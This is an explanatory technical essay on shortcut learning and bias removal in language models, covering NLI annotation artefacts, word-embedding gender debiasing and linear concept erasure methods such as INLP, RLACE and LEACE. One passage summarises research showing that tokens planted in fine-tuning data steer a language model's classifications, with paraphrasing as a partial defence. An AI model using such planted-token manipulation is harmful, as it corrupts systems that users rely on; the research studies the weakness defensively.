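# Limits of removing spurious features from language models by concept projection and by training against hypothesised biases

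## Spurious features, shortcuts and two ways to counter them

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but whose relation to the label changes elsewhere. A model that uses such a feature has learned a shortcut. It scores well on test data that resemble its training data but can fail badly on data from another source.

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative, using reviews from two websites. One site's export software puts "#" before every text, and that site's users like most films, so "#" is correlated with the positive label in the training data. The classifier can do well on this data by checking for "#", but if it does, it will mislabel negative reviews from the same site. This is a symbol-level shortcut, meaning one that relies on the presence of a single token or character string.

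### From text to prediction

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) adjusted during training so that tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. In older systems, a word had the same embedding wherever it occurred. In a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and later large language models, each layer also adds some information from the surrounding tokens to each token's vector.

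A sentence representation is one vector for a whole text. A crude way to get one is to average the embeddings of its words. Transformer classifiers more often use the vector at one position, such as the last token.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks the label according to whether the sum is above or below zero. This divides the space of representations with one flat boundary. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains on the internal representation of an already trained model to test what information the representation contains. If a probe can tell which reviews began with "#", the representation contains that information, but the model may not use it for its own predictions.

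### A definition by distribution shift

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, gave the idea a precise form. They split the input x into two parts: b(x), the biased features, and g(x), the features with a stable relation to the label y. They assume that the two parts are independent of each other once the label is fixed. The training distribution p then factorises as

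p(x, y) = p(g(x) | y) · p(y | b(x)) · p(b(x)).

Let q be the distribution at test time. The stable part has the same distribution given y as before, p(g(x) | y) = q(g(x) | y), and the biased features are as frequent as before, p(b(x)) = q(b(x)). Only the middle factor changes, so p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)).

In an invented example, 95% of the training film reviews with "#" are positive, so the odds that such a review is positive are 19 to 1. One mildly negative review has "#" before it, and its wording is five times as likely in a negative review as in a positive one. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly combines the two pieces of evidence into odds of 19 to 5, a 79% chance that the review is positive. If only half of the "#" reviews at test time are positive, the correct odds are 1 to 5, or about 17%. The model's estimate is correct for the training distribution, so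 more data of the same kind would only reinforce the 19 to 1 odds.

To catch the error one needs a shortcut-free test set, that is, test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use much the same definition for large language models as was used for the models of 2019. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, they describe shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may not hold at test time.

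### Natural language inference and the habits of crowd workers

Much of the research on textual shortcuts uses natural language inference (NLI). The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true.

Two datasets dominate this literature. SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs, with premises from image captions. MNLI (also called MultiNLI) has about 393,000, with premises from a wider range of genres. For both datasets, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", one SNLI worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock" (entailment), "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" (neutral)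 and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" (contradiction).

People who write thousands of such sentences fall into habits. They drop details to get an entailment, add a purpose to get a neutral sentence and add a negation to get a contradiction. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, although the task makes no sense without the premises. The classifier found the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of MNLI's, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Even the most telling words were not very frequent, so there must be many different artefacts, which matters for any remedy that requires somebody to list them.

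Language models produce these artefacts too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the test on hypotheses written by language models. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses reached 72% on SNLI's evaluation set and 88% on one generated by GPT-4. Replacing crowd workers with a model seems to have kept the old artefacts and, if anything, made them more predictive of the label.

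Negation is the standard example of this problem. Nobody can judge whether two sentences contradict each other while ignoring the word "not", but a model can also use it as a shortcut to the label "contradiction". He and colleagues point out that a model that relies on this shortcut will find a contradiction between "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats". In their words, "It is not the features that are biased but their relation with the label."

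Gururangan and colleagues explain why it is hard to repair the data by removing the giveaway examples. If one removes all the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and its absence from contradictions is a new artefact.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish spurious features using two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example would change the example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one associated with the feature. For "#" in a film review, both are zero, so an ideal model would ignore it. For "not" and the label "contradiction", necessity is high and sufficiency is low, so an ideal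 model needs the word but must combine it with the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues argue that many of the spurious features in the NLP literature resemble "not" more than "#".

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), which criticises how often authors invoke spurious correlations without defining them, discusses a stricter view that in a language task every simple correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious. On that view, "brilliant" in a film review is as spurious a feature as "#". The causal view, which calls a correlation spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation, fits practice better, since nobody wants a sentiment classifier that ignores "brilliant". But both words predict the positive label in the training data, so telling them apart requires knowledge from outside the data.

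### One symbol, a relation, or many words

Spurious features differ in how the text carries them, and this turns out to matter a good deal for whether a remedy works.

A spurious feature can be a single symbol, such as "#", which a program could delete with one line of code if anybody knew to look for it. Researchers like to plant such markers because they can control exactly how strongly the markers correlate with the label. For example, He and colleagues put the name of a label before the hypothesis, using the correct label in some proportion of the training examples and a random one in the rest. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to the end of the hypothesis in a quarter of MNLI examples, 90% of which were neutral. Real datasets contain similar markers by accident, such as leftover markup, templates or metadata.

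A spurious feature can be a relation between parts of the input rather than a particular token. The best-known case is word overlap. In MNLI, when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could fit those by learning a second shortcut based on negation and still keep the first.

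To find out whether models had adopted the rule, McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set, HANS, from templates. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, all with high overlap, and in half of them the premise does not entail the hypothesis. One pair runs:

- Premise: "The doctor was paid by the actor."
- Hypothesis: "The doctor paid the actor."

They tested four models, including BERT. All four were nearly always right when the correct answer was "entailment". When it was not, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while random guessing would score 50%. BERT got none right when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object.

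Those results are for 2019 models, and the failure shrank with the next generation. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, BERT-base scored 12.9% on the non-entailment half of HANS, and the larger RoBERTa-large scored 56.2%. They also found that RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on MNLI's own high-overlap pairs without entailment. HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and "probably", so a low HANS score reflects both reliance on overlap and unfamiliarity with those constructions.

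Gender is a concept spread over many words. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the first sentence. Gender helps predict occupation in this data because most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men. For each occupation, the researchers compared the share of women whom the classifier identified correctly with the share of men. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifier did on women relative to men.

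De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from every biography. The gaps shrank but did not disappear. With averaged word embeddings, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.86 to 0.71. Other words in a biography also correlate with gender, and there is no obvious way to list them all.

### Current models and a single token

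Even models with far more pretraining can learn a shortcut as crude as a single symbol. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LoRA Users Beware* by fine-tuning language models with LoRA, a popular, low-compute method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small additional matrices. In one experiment they inserted a single date at a random place in every training text of one class, then added a date to every test text, whatever its class. The base model had put 14,003 of the 25,000 test texts into class 0 and 10,997 into class 1. After training with the date in class 0 texts, the model put 24,686 into class 0. With the date in class 1 texts, it put 24,488 into class 1.

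In that extreme case, the token marks every training example of its class. For milder settings, Mateos Salles and colleagues report how much better a model does on test texts with the matching tokens than on clean ones. When half of the training samples contained tokens, making up a tenth of each text's length, the difference on film reviews was about one percentage point for Llama-3-8B and about twelve for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the largest they tried. Size alone therefore does not protect a model, though the effect varies widely. The measure also has a ceiling, since tokens can add little to the score of a model that already classifies clean reviews almost perfectly.

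Paraphrasing the inputs with another language model only partly prevented manipulation. Over one set of tests, the rate of successful manipulation fell from 50.1% to 18.8%. The paraphrases mostly dropped stray markup and exclamation marks but tended to keep dates and names, which look like content. In the settings where the paraphrase kept the token more than three quarters of the time, manipulation succeeded in 62% to 85% of attempts.

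### Delete the feature, or stop rewarding it

If one cannot reliably clean the text, one can intervene further along, and there are two places to do it.

One strategy deletes the feature from the representation. The developer looks for the direction or directions in the vector space that encode a concept (the concept subspace) and uses a projection to remove that component from every vector. For gender, the direction might come from the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". The developer then gives the projected vectors to a classifier, hoping that it can no longer use the concept.

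The other strategy changes what training rewards and leaves the representation alone. The developer guesses where the bias lies, for instance in the hypothesis sentence, and trains a deliberately limited "biased model" on only that part of the input. A shortcut could solve the examples this model gets right, so a second, debiased model gets little credit for them and must learn from the rest. He et al. chose this route because biased features in text are often entangled with meaning, and deleting them would also remove useful information.

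Both methods require someone to know in advance which concept to delete or where to suspect the bias. He and colleagues write that without examples from the test distribution or any other information about b(x), good performance on that distribution is impossible.

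## Removing the gender direction from word embeddings

The best-known method for deleting a concept from a representation predates transformers and applies to embeddings in which each word has one fixed vector. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a popular set of such vectors, trained with the word2vec algorithm on Google News articles. Differences between these vectors often correspond to relationships between words. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so arithmetic on the vectors can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to ...". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker".

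Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep the first analogy and remove the second, so they separated gender-specific words, such as "queen" and "brother", from all the others, which they treated as gender-neutral. Their main method, hard debiasing, removes gender from the neutral words and leaves it in the specific ones.

### Finding the direction

The vector difference between "she" and "he" is only roughly parallel to the one between "woman" and "man", because "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and every pair has associations of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and computed the top principal component of the ten differences, which is the single direction that accounts for the most variation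 among them. This direction accounted for most of the variation and, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction g.

All the word vectors also have length 1. The dot product w·g (the sum of the products of matching entries) then gives a word's gender component, which is positive for words that lean towards "she" and negative for words that lean towards "he". Over 327 occupation words, its average size was 0.08, where 1 would mean that the word's vector points exactly along g.

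### Neutralising and equalising

The neutralising step deletes the gender component of every neutral word:

w′ = w − (w·g)g

The method then rescales w′ to length 1. The two words in a gendered pair can also differ in directions other than g, so the equalising step replaces each word's component outside g with the average of the two. It then gives the words opposite components along g, equal in size and chosen so that both vectors have length 1.

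An invented example in three dimensions shows why both steps are necessary. Let g be (1, 0, 0), and let

- nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- she = (0.8, 0.36, 0.48)
- he = (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48).

The dot product of "nurse" is 0.77 with "she" and 0.15 with "he", so "nurse" is much closer to "she". Neutralising removes its gender component of 0.6, leaving (0, 0.8, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) after rescaling. The dot products are now 0.36 with "she" and 0.64 with "he", so "nurse" is closer to "he", because "she" and "he" also differ in the second coordinate. Equalising changes "she" to (0.72, 0.5, 0.48) and "he" to (−0.72, 0.5, 0.48), and the dot product of "nurse" with each is then 0.5.

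Equalising removes some useful differences between the words in a pair. For example, "grandfather" has a use as a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", that "grandmother" lacks, and equalising the two words removes that distinction.

Removing the gender direction also requires deciding which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions and trained a linear classifier to find more, which gave 6,449 in a vocabulary of three million. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" on this gender-specific list but not "godfather". They tested the list on strongly gendered analogies, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing with the list preserved 80.0% of the stereotyped analogies and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, roughly the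 reverse of the aim. They then chose which words to debias by comparing each word's component along a direction from pairs like man/woman with its component along a direction from stereotyped pairs like doctor/midwife. With these words, the same projection preserved 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

### What the projection guarantees

After both steps, every neutralised word is equally close to both members of each equalised pair. This is because the neutralised word has no component along g and the members of the pair differ only along g, so the word's dot product with their difference is zero. For example, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather" before the two steps, and is equally close to both afterwards.

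To test how debiasing affects analogies, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 best completions of "she is to x as he is to y" and showed each to ten crowd workers. The share of analogies that at least half of the workers judged to reflect a gender stereotype fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% after. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved a stronger result. The word2vec and GloVe algorithms learn vectors that approximately reproduce a table M of statistics about which words occur near each other. The entry M(w, x) is the dot product of the vector for w and a second vector, x_c, which represents x as a neighbour of other words. Given a set S of word pairs, a word w is unbiased with respect to S if M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S. For the pair male/female, this means that the row for w has the same entry for "male"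 as for "female".

The debiasing theorem concerns a projection that deletes from w all the directions spanned by the differences x − y. The remaining vector, w_d, satisfies w_d·(x − y) = 0 for every pair in S. If the embedding reproduces M exactly, then under some conditions on its geometry the neighbour vectors are the word vectors multiplied by a constant λ. It follows that

w_d·(x_c − y_c) = λ w_d·(x − y) = 0,

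so the table that one would rebuild from the new vectors is unbiased with respect to S. In this sense, projection is equivalent to training on a corpus without the association.

The original hard debiasing method does not meet the theorem's conditions. It deletes only one principal component, but ten word pairs can span ten directions. It also rescales the vectors to length 1 first, which discards information needed to rebuild M. In addition, real embeddings reproduce M only approximately.

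Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem applies only to the word pairs in S. If S contains only man/woman, it does not cover policeman/policewoman, because the difference between those two vectors may point in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that debiasing with an incomplete set of pairs is not the same as "erasing all vestiges of gender".

### What remains in the other directions

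Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the distances between neutral words. In their embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations at the softball end of the softball-football scale, but "bookkeeper" still was. They had no ground truth for such indirect effects and did not evaluate them beyond this example.

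In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured the effect across the vocabulary in hard-debiased word2vec and gender-neutral GloVe. The latter, a method by Zhao and colleagues, trains new vectors and pushes gender information into the last coordinate, which the user can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg compared each set of debiased vectors with ordinary ones, excluding words that the original methods list as gender-specific. They measured a word's original bias as its component along "he" minus "she" in the ordinary embedding.

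The clustering test used the k-means algorithm to sort the debiased vectors of the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words into two groups by distance, without gender labels. It then measured how well the groups matched the words' original bias. Random grouping would match the original bias for about 50% of the words.

For the classification test, they took the 5,000 most biased words, half male-biased and half female-biased. They trained a classifier with a non-linear boundary (a support vector machine with an RBF kernel) on 1,000 of these words and used it to predict the original bias of the other 4,000.

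They also counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours were male-biased or female-biased, and correlated this with the word's original bias.

| Test | Word2vec: ordinary | Word2vec: hard-debiased | GloVe: ordinary | GloVe: gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
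| Correlation of neighbours with original bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, for professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The clustering result is more damaging because it means that projecting out one direction does not hide gender even from linear methods. With two clusters, k-means divides the space with a flat boundary halfway between the cluster centres, so a linear classifier could separate the words just as well.

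Gonen and Goldberg explain this by noting that most pairs of words keep nearly the same similarity after debiasing. Suppose the invented example also contains "receptionist", at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Its dot product with "nurse" falls only from 0.87 to 0.80 after neutralising, although both words had a very large gender component.

The gender direction is a good measure of a word's association with gender, but removing it leaves most of what produced the association in place. Real words have small gender components, so the removal changes their similarities only slightly. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (Yang and Feng, 2020) reports that in a GloVe embedding, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.27 to "dancer", compared with 0.09 for "colonel". The component of "nurse" along the gender direction is 0.21 towards female. If "dancer" leaned equally far,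 the gender direction would contribute only 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.04, to the similarity of the two words. Deleting it and rescaling would lower that similarity from 0.27 to about 0.24. The rest comes from the other 299 dimensions, where words that occur in similar contexts stay close together. "Nurse" therefore moves away from "she" but stays near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

These tests are limited to the most biased words in the vocabulary, and some of these are hardly neutral, such as "mums" and "breastfeeding" at the top of the female list. The male list includes "rookie", "training_camp" and "teammates", so the k-means clusters may partly reflect sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already warned that two words with the same gender bias can be similar for good reasons, as with "mathematician" and "geometry". But a classifier can use gender without separating it from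 sport, as long as the two are correlated in its training data.

Gonen and Goldberg also applied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether, for example, male names are closer to career words and female names to family words. They still found significant associations after debiasing. This evidence is weaker than the clustering and classification results, which do not depend on WEAT. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT overestimates associations and depends heavily on the choice of words. In one of their examples, "door" is significantly more male than "curtain" when "masculine" and "feminine" represent gender, but significantly more female when "man" and "woman" do.

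### Attempts at repair

Several groups tried to improve hard debiasing in response. Three of them used the tests by Gonen and Goldberg as well as WinoBias, a test for programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. WinoBias includes sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". The gap is the difference in score between sentences that fit the occupational stereotype and sentences that go against it. Each cell in the table gives the result for hard debiasing, then for the repair.

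| Repair | Clusters match original bias | Classifier accuracy on unseen words | WinoBias gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-Hard Debias (Wang and colleagues) | 68.1% → 59.5% | no test | 19.7 → 7.7 |
| Half-sibling regression (Yang and Feng) | 80.5% → 94.1% | 90.7% → 90.6% | 15.7 → 2.0 |
| MDR Cluster-Debias (Du and Joseph) | 92.5% → 55.6% | 89% → 51.8% | 14.4 → 13.9 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they retrained GloVe on a corpus with extra copies of sentences containing "boy", the length of the boy/girl difference vector changed by 5.8%, and that of man/woman by 1.8%. Their method therefore deletes a frequency-related direction before applying hard debiasing. They test the principal components of the most biased words one at a time and delete the one whose removal makes the words hardest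 to cluster by gender. The improvement in clustering is therefore partly built into the method. The smaller WinoBias gap is better evidence because the choice of direction did not depend on it.

Yang and Feng assume a causal model in which a neutral word's vector comes from both gender and meaning, while a gender-specific word's vector comes from little besides gender. Any part of the neutral vectors that one can predict from the gender-specific ones should then be gender. They predict this part with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, and subtract it from the neutral vectors. This almost closed the WinoBias gap but evidently removed almost no recoverable gender information. A classifier could recover the original bias as accurately as it could after hard debiasing, and the clusters became more distinct.

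Gender may lie in a curved subspace rather than a flat one, but that alone probably does not explain the leftover bias. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested a kernelised version of hard debiasing, which can remove a curved subspace, and found that it performed about as well as the linear version.

Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, came closest to passing Gonen and Goldberg's tests. They computed the top principal component of the 1,000 words nearest to each of "he" and "she", and removed this direction from every word. This brought clustering accuracy down to 53%, close to chance, but the non-linear classifier still reached 80%. They then added a preliminary step that re-embeds the whole vocabulary with a non-linear method meant to flatten curved structure. With both steps, the classifier's accuracy also fell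 almost to chance. The size of the improvement over hard debiasing is uncertain, because the hard debiasing figures in the first two columns of their row come from Gonen and Goldberg's word2vec experiment, whereas Du and Joseph used GloVe.

In applications, the WinoBias gap was hardly smaller than with hard debiasing. The accuracy of a sentiment classifier for IMDB film reviews fell from 80.9% with ordinary GloVe vectors to 68.5%, though there was no comparable loss on a second set of film reviews. Du and Joseph conclude that the embeddings must encode gender in ways that the clustering tests also miss, and warn against fixing one measure after another.

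Results for plain hard debiasing also vary between studies. Its clustering score is 92.5% in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment and 68.1% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used GloVe and did not rescale the vectors. How much gender information remains after the projection therefore depends a good deal on the embedding and the details of the procedure. Later methods repeat the projection with newly learned directions, or compute a projection that is optimal for a given set of labels.

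### A hiring classifier that never sees "he" or "she"

Suppose a company trains a classifier on its past hiring decisions, which favoured men. The company removes names, pronouns and all other explicitly gendered words from the résumés and represents the remaining words with hard-debiased embeddings. Each remaining word is now equally close to "he" and "she". But "he" and "she" don't occur in any résumé, so this doesn't limit what the classifier can learn. The classifier uses the positions of the résumé words relative to each other, which debiasing has hardly changed.

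If the company often rejected applicants whose résumés mentioned "receptionist" or "caregiver", the classifier can learn to give low scores to that region of the space. Other stereotypically female words in the same region will then lower an applicant's score too, even if they never appeared in the training data. Gonen and Goldberg showed that this kind of generalisation is possible by training a classifier on 1,000 words that generalised to 4,000 others. They give a résumé classifier as an example of the danger but did not train one, so their experiments show that such discrimination is possible but don't measure how much would occur.

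When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the gender gaps of their occupation classifiers shrank only modestly. This suggests that classifiers do use the remaining cues to gender, although those experiments used ordinary embeddings. The improvements on WinoBias are less relevant to hiring, because a program that resolves pronouns has to relate "nurse" to "he" or "she", and hard debiasing equalises that relationship. To find out whether the hiring classifier discriminates, the company would have to compare its decisions for equally qualified men and women, which requires knowing the applicants' gender even though the classifier is not given it.

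## Linear concept erasure and its cost when concept and label are correlated

Hard debiasing deletes one direction, computed from ten hand-picked word pairs, and Gonen and Goldberg's tests showed that the other directions still hold a lot of gender information. Later methods use labelled examples to learn which directions to delete. For example, a developer might label each biography in a set as describing a man or a woman, and an algorithm then finds the directions that predict this label. This also works for representations of whole texts, which have no natural counterparts to "he" and "she".

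These methods, known as concept erasure, offer a much stronger guarantee than hard debiasing. But the guarantee has a drawback when the concept is correlated with the label the classifier should predict, and a spurious feature is by definition correlated with the label in the training data.

### Learning what to delete

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), from 2020, repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations. Its weights form a vector θ.
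2. Delete the component along θ from every representation, replacing x with x − (θ·x / θ·θ)θ.

The next classifier has to predict the concept from what is left. The procedure stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing. After k rounds, the procedure has removed k directions.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for linear regression, INLP can remove more directions than necessary. Let X be the matrix with one representation per row, and z the vector of concept labels. Deleting the single direction Xᵀz, the covariance between the representations and the concept, is enough to make linear regression useless for predicting the concept. INLP instead deletes the direction of the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz, which generally differs from Xᵀz, so it then has to delete more directions.

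The alternative they proposed, RLACE, treats erasure as a game between two players. One chooses a linear classifier's weights to predict the concept as well as possible, and the other tries to make that prediction as bad as possible by choosing a projection that removes a fixed number of directions. The game is hard to solve directly because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore also allows averages of projections, and it improves each player's choice in turn by small steps.

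### Linear guardedness and LEACE

INLP and RLACE both search for a suitable projection, whereas *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for it. The paper starts from linear guardedness, which holds when no linear classifier can predict the concept from the representation with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This must be true for every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression.

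They proved that a representation x linearly guards a concept z exactly when

Cov(x, z) = 0,

meaning that every number in the representation has zero covariance with the concept. This is the same as requiring the average representation to be equal for every value of the concept, so that men's biographies have the same average vector as women's.

Equal averages are enough because the loss is convex, so replacing every representation with its group's average can't increase a linear classifier's expected loss. If all groups have the same average, the classifier then gets the same input for every example and can only make a constant guess. Its loss on the original data therefore can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

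Many projections satisfy the condition. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance. For a concept with two values, let c be the vector Cov(x, z), μ the average representation and Σ the covariance matrix of the representation. If Σ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

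LEACE thus moves every vector along the single direction c. The fraction determines how far each vector moves and accounts for the correlations between the numbers in the representation. The covariance of r(x) with z is then c − c = 0, as required.

Belrose and colleagues compared the methods by removing part of speech, a concept with 18 values, from BERT's representations of words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common value. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. RLACE came close to LEACE's result when removing gender from BERT's representations of the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, but took about a hundred times as long.

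The gender experiment also tested an already trained BERT occupation classifier, measuring the gaps between women and men as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. LEACE lowered the root mean square of these gaps from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

### What the guarantee does not cover

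In the same experiment, Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier on the erased representations. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, most of the way back to its original value. Linear guardedness permits this because it makes the mean representations of men and women equal over the whole dataset, but not necessarily within an occupation such as surgeon. A classifier trained after the erasure can use the differences that remain within occupations.

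A non-linear classifier can also recover a concept that no linear classifier can predict. In an invented one-dimensional example, half of the men are at −1, the other half are at 1, and all the women are at 0. Both groups average 0, so the representation linearly guards gender. But a classifier that checks whether a point is more than 0.5 from 0 always predicts gender correctly.

In practice, nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of an erased attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to representations of CelebA face photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. Recovery of the erased attribute was measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance. On new photographs, linear classifiers reached 0.54 to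 0.55, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. These results are for images, but LEACE's guarantee and formula are the same for text.

A language model's later layers are non-linear, so they can make an erased concept linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. It fits the layers from first to last because each deletion changes the input to the following layers. When they scrubbed part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. The model's weights were fixed in this experiment, and Belrose and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model might learn to encode the concept non-linearly if training continued.

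Even the linear guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. A linear probe trained and tested on that data will perform at chance by construction, so this common check does not test whether the erasure holds on new data.

Erasure also leaves a pattern in the data used to fit the eraser. Suppose a group has n examples and, after erasure, the same average μ as the other group. For any example x in the group, the other n − 1 examples average μ − (x − μ)/(n − 1), which lies on the opposite side of μ from x. So x is closer to the average of the other group than to the average of the rest of its own. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, found that examples tend to lie near examples with the opposite label, and that one can sometimes reconstruct the erased labels from this pattern. Anyone who shares an erased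 dataset, or trains on it, should therefore fit the eraser on separate data.

### When the concept predicts the label

An invented example shows what linear guardedness does to a shortcut. Let the label y and the shortcut z each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, with E[yz] = ρ. If ρ = 0.9, they agree in 95% of the training examples. The representation consists of two numbers, m and z, where m = y + independent noise. An ideal classifier would use m and ignore z.

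The covariance of m with z is ρ, because m contains y. The covariance of z with itself is 1. The only linear feature of this representation that is uncorrelated with z, apart from rescaling, is therefore

m − ρz.

This feature's covariance with y is 1 − ρ², compared with 1 for m, so at ρ = 0.9 it is only 0.19. At ρ = 1, the label and the shortcut always agree, so m − z is pure noise and the erasure has removed all information about the label.

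Worse, the feature still depends on z, but with the opposite sign. If z and y become independent at test time, the average of m − 0.9z is 0.1y where z agrees with y, and 1.9y where it doesn't. A classifier trained on this feature does badly on the examples where z agrees with y, which the shortcut used to make easy.

If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, we can calculate the accuracy of three classifiers: the best one for the training distribution without erasure, the best one after erasing z from the correlated training data, and one that uses only m.

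| Classifier | Shortcut agrees with label | Shortcut disagrees with label | Shortcut-free test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99% | 32% | 66% |
| Eraser fitted on correlated data | 54% | 97% | 76% |
| m alone | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Erasure helps on the shortcut-free test set, but closes only about half the gap to the ideal classifier. On new data that resemble the training data, it lowers accuracy from 96% to 56%.

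Fitting the eraser on balanced data avoids the problem. If y and z are independent in the fitting data, m has no covariance with z, so the eraser deletes z and leaves m. But this requires someone to have labelled the shortcut in enough examples where it disagrees with the label y, and there are no such examples when ρ = 1.

INLP runs into the same conflict. Suppose it uses linear regression to predict z. In the first round, all the weight falls on z itself, so INLP deletes z and leaves m, which is the ideal result. But m still predicts z through its correlation with y, so INLP continues and deletes m in the second round. The regression found the right direction in the first round, so the failure comes from the aim of making z unpredictable from the representation.

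### The conflict in general

He, Li and colleagues proved that this conflict doesn't depend on the details of the example. If a label and a concept with two values each are correlated, no representation can have all three of these properties:

- it linearly guards the concept over the whole dataset
- it linearly guards the concept among the examples with any given label
- the average representation differs between the two labels, so that a linear classifier can use it.

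In the invented example, 95% of the examples with z = 1 are positive, compared with 5% of those with z = −1. If a linear score for the label depended only on the label, its average would be higher for z = 1. Linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires the two averages to be equal. Among examples with the same label, the score therefore usually has to be lower for z = 1 than for z = −1, which is why z has a negative sign in m − ρz.

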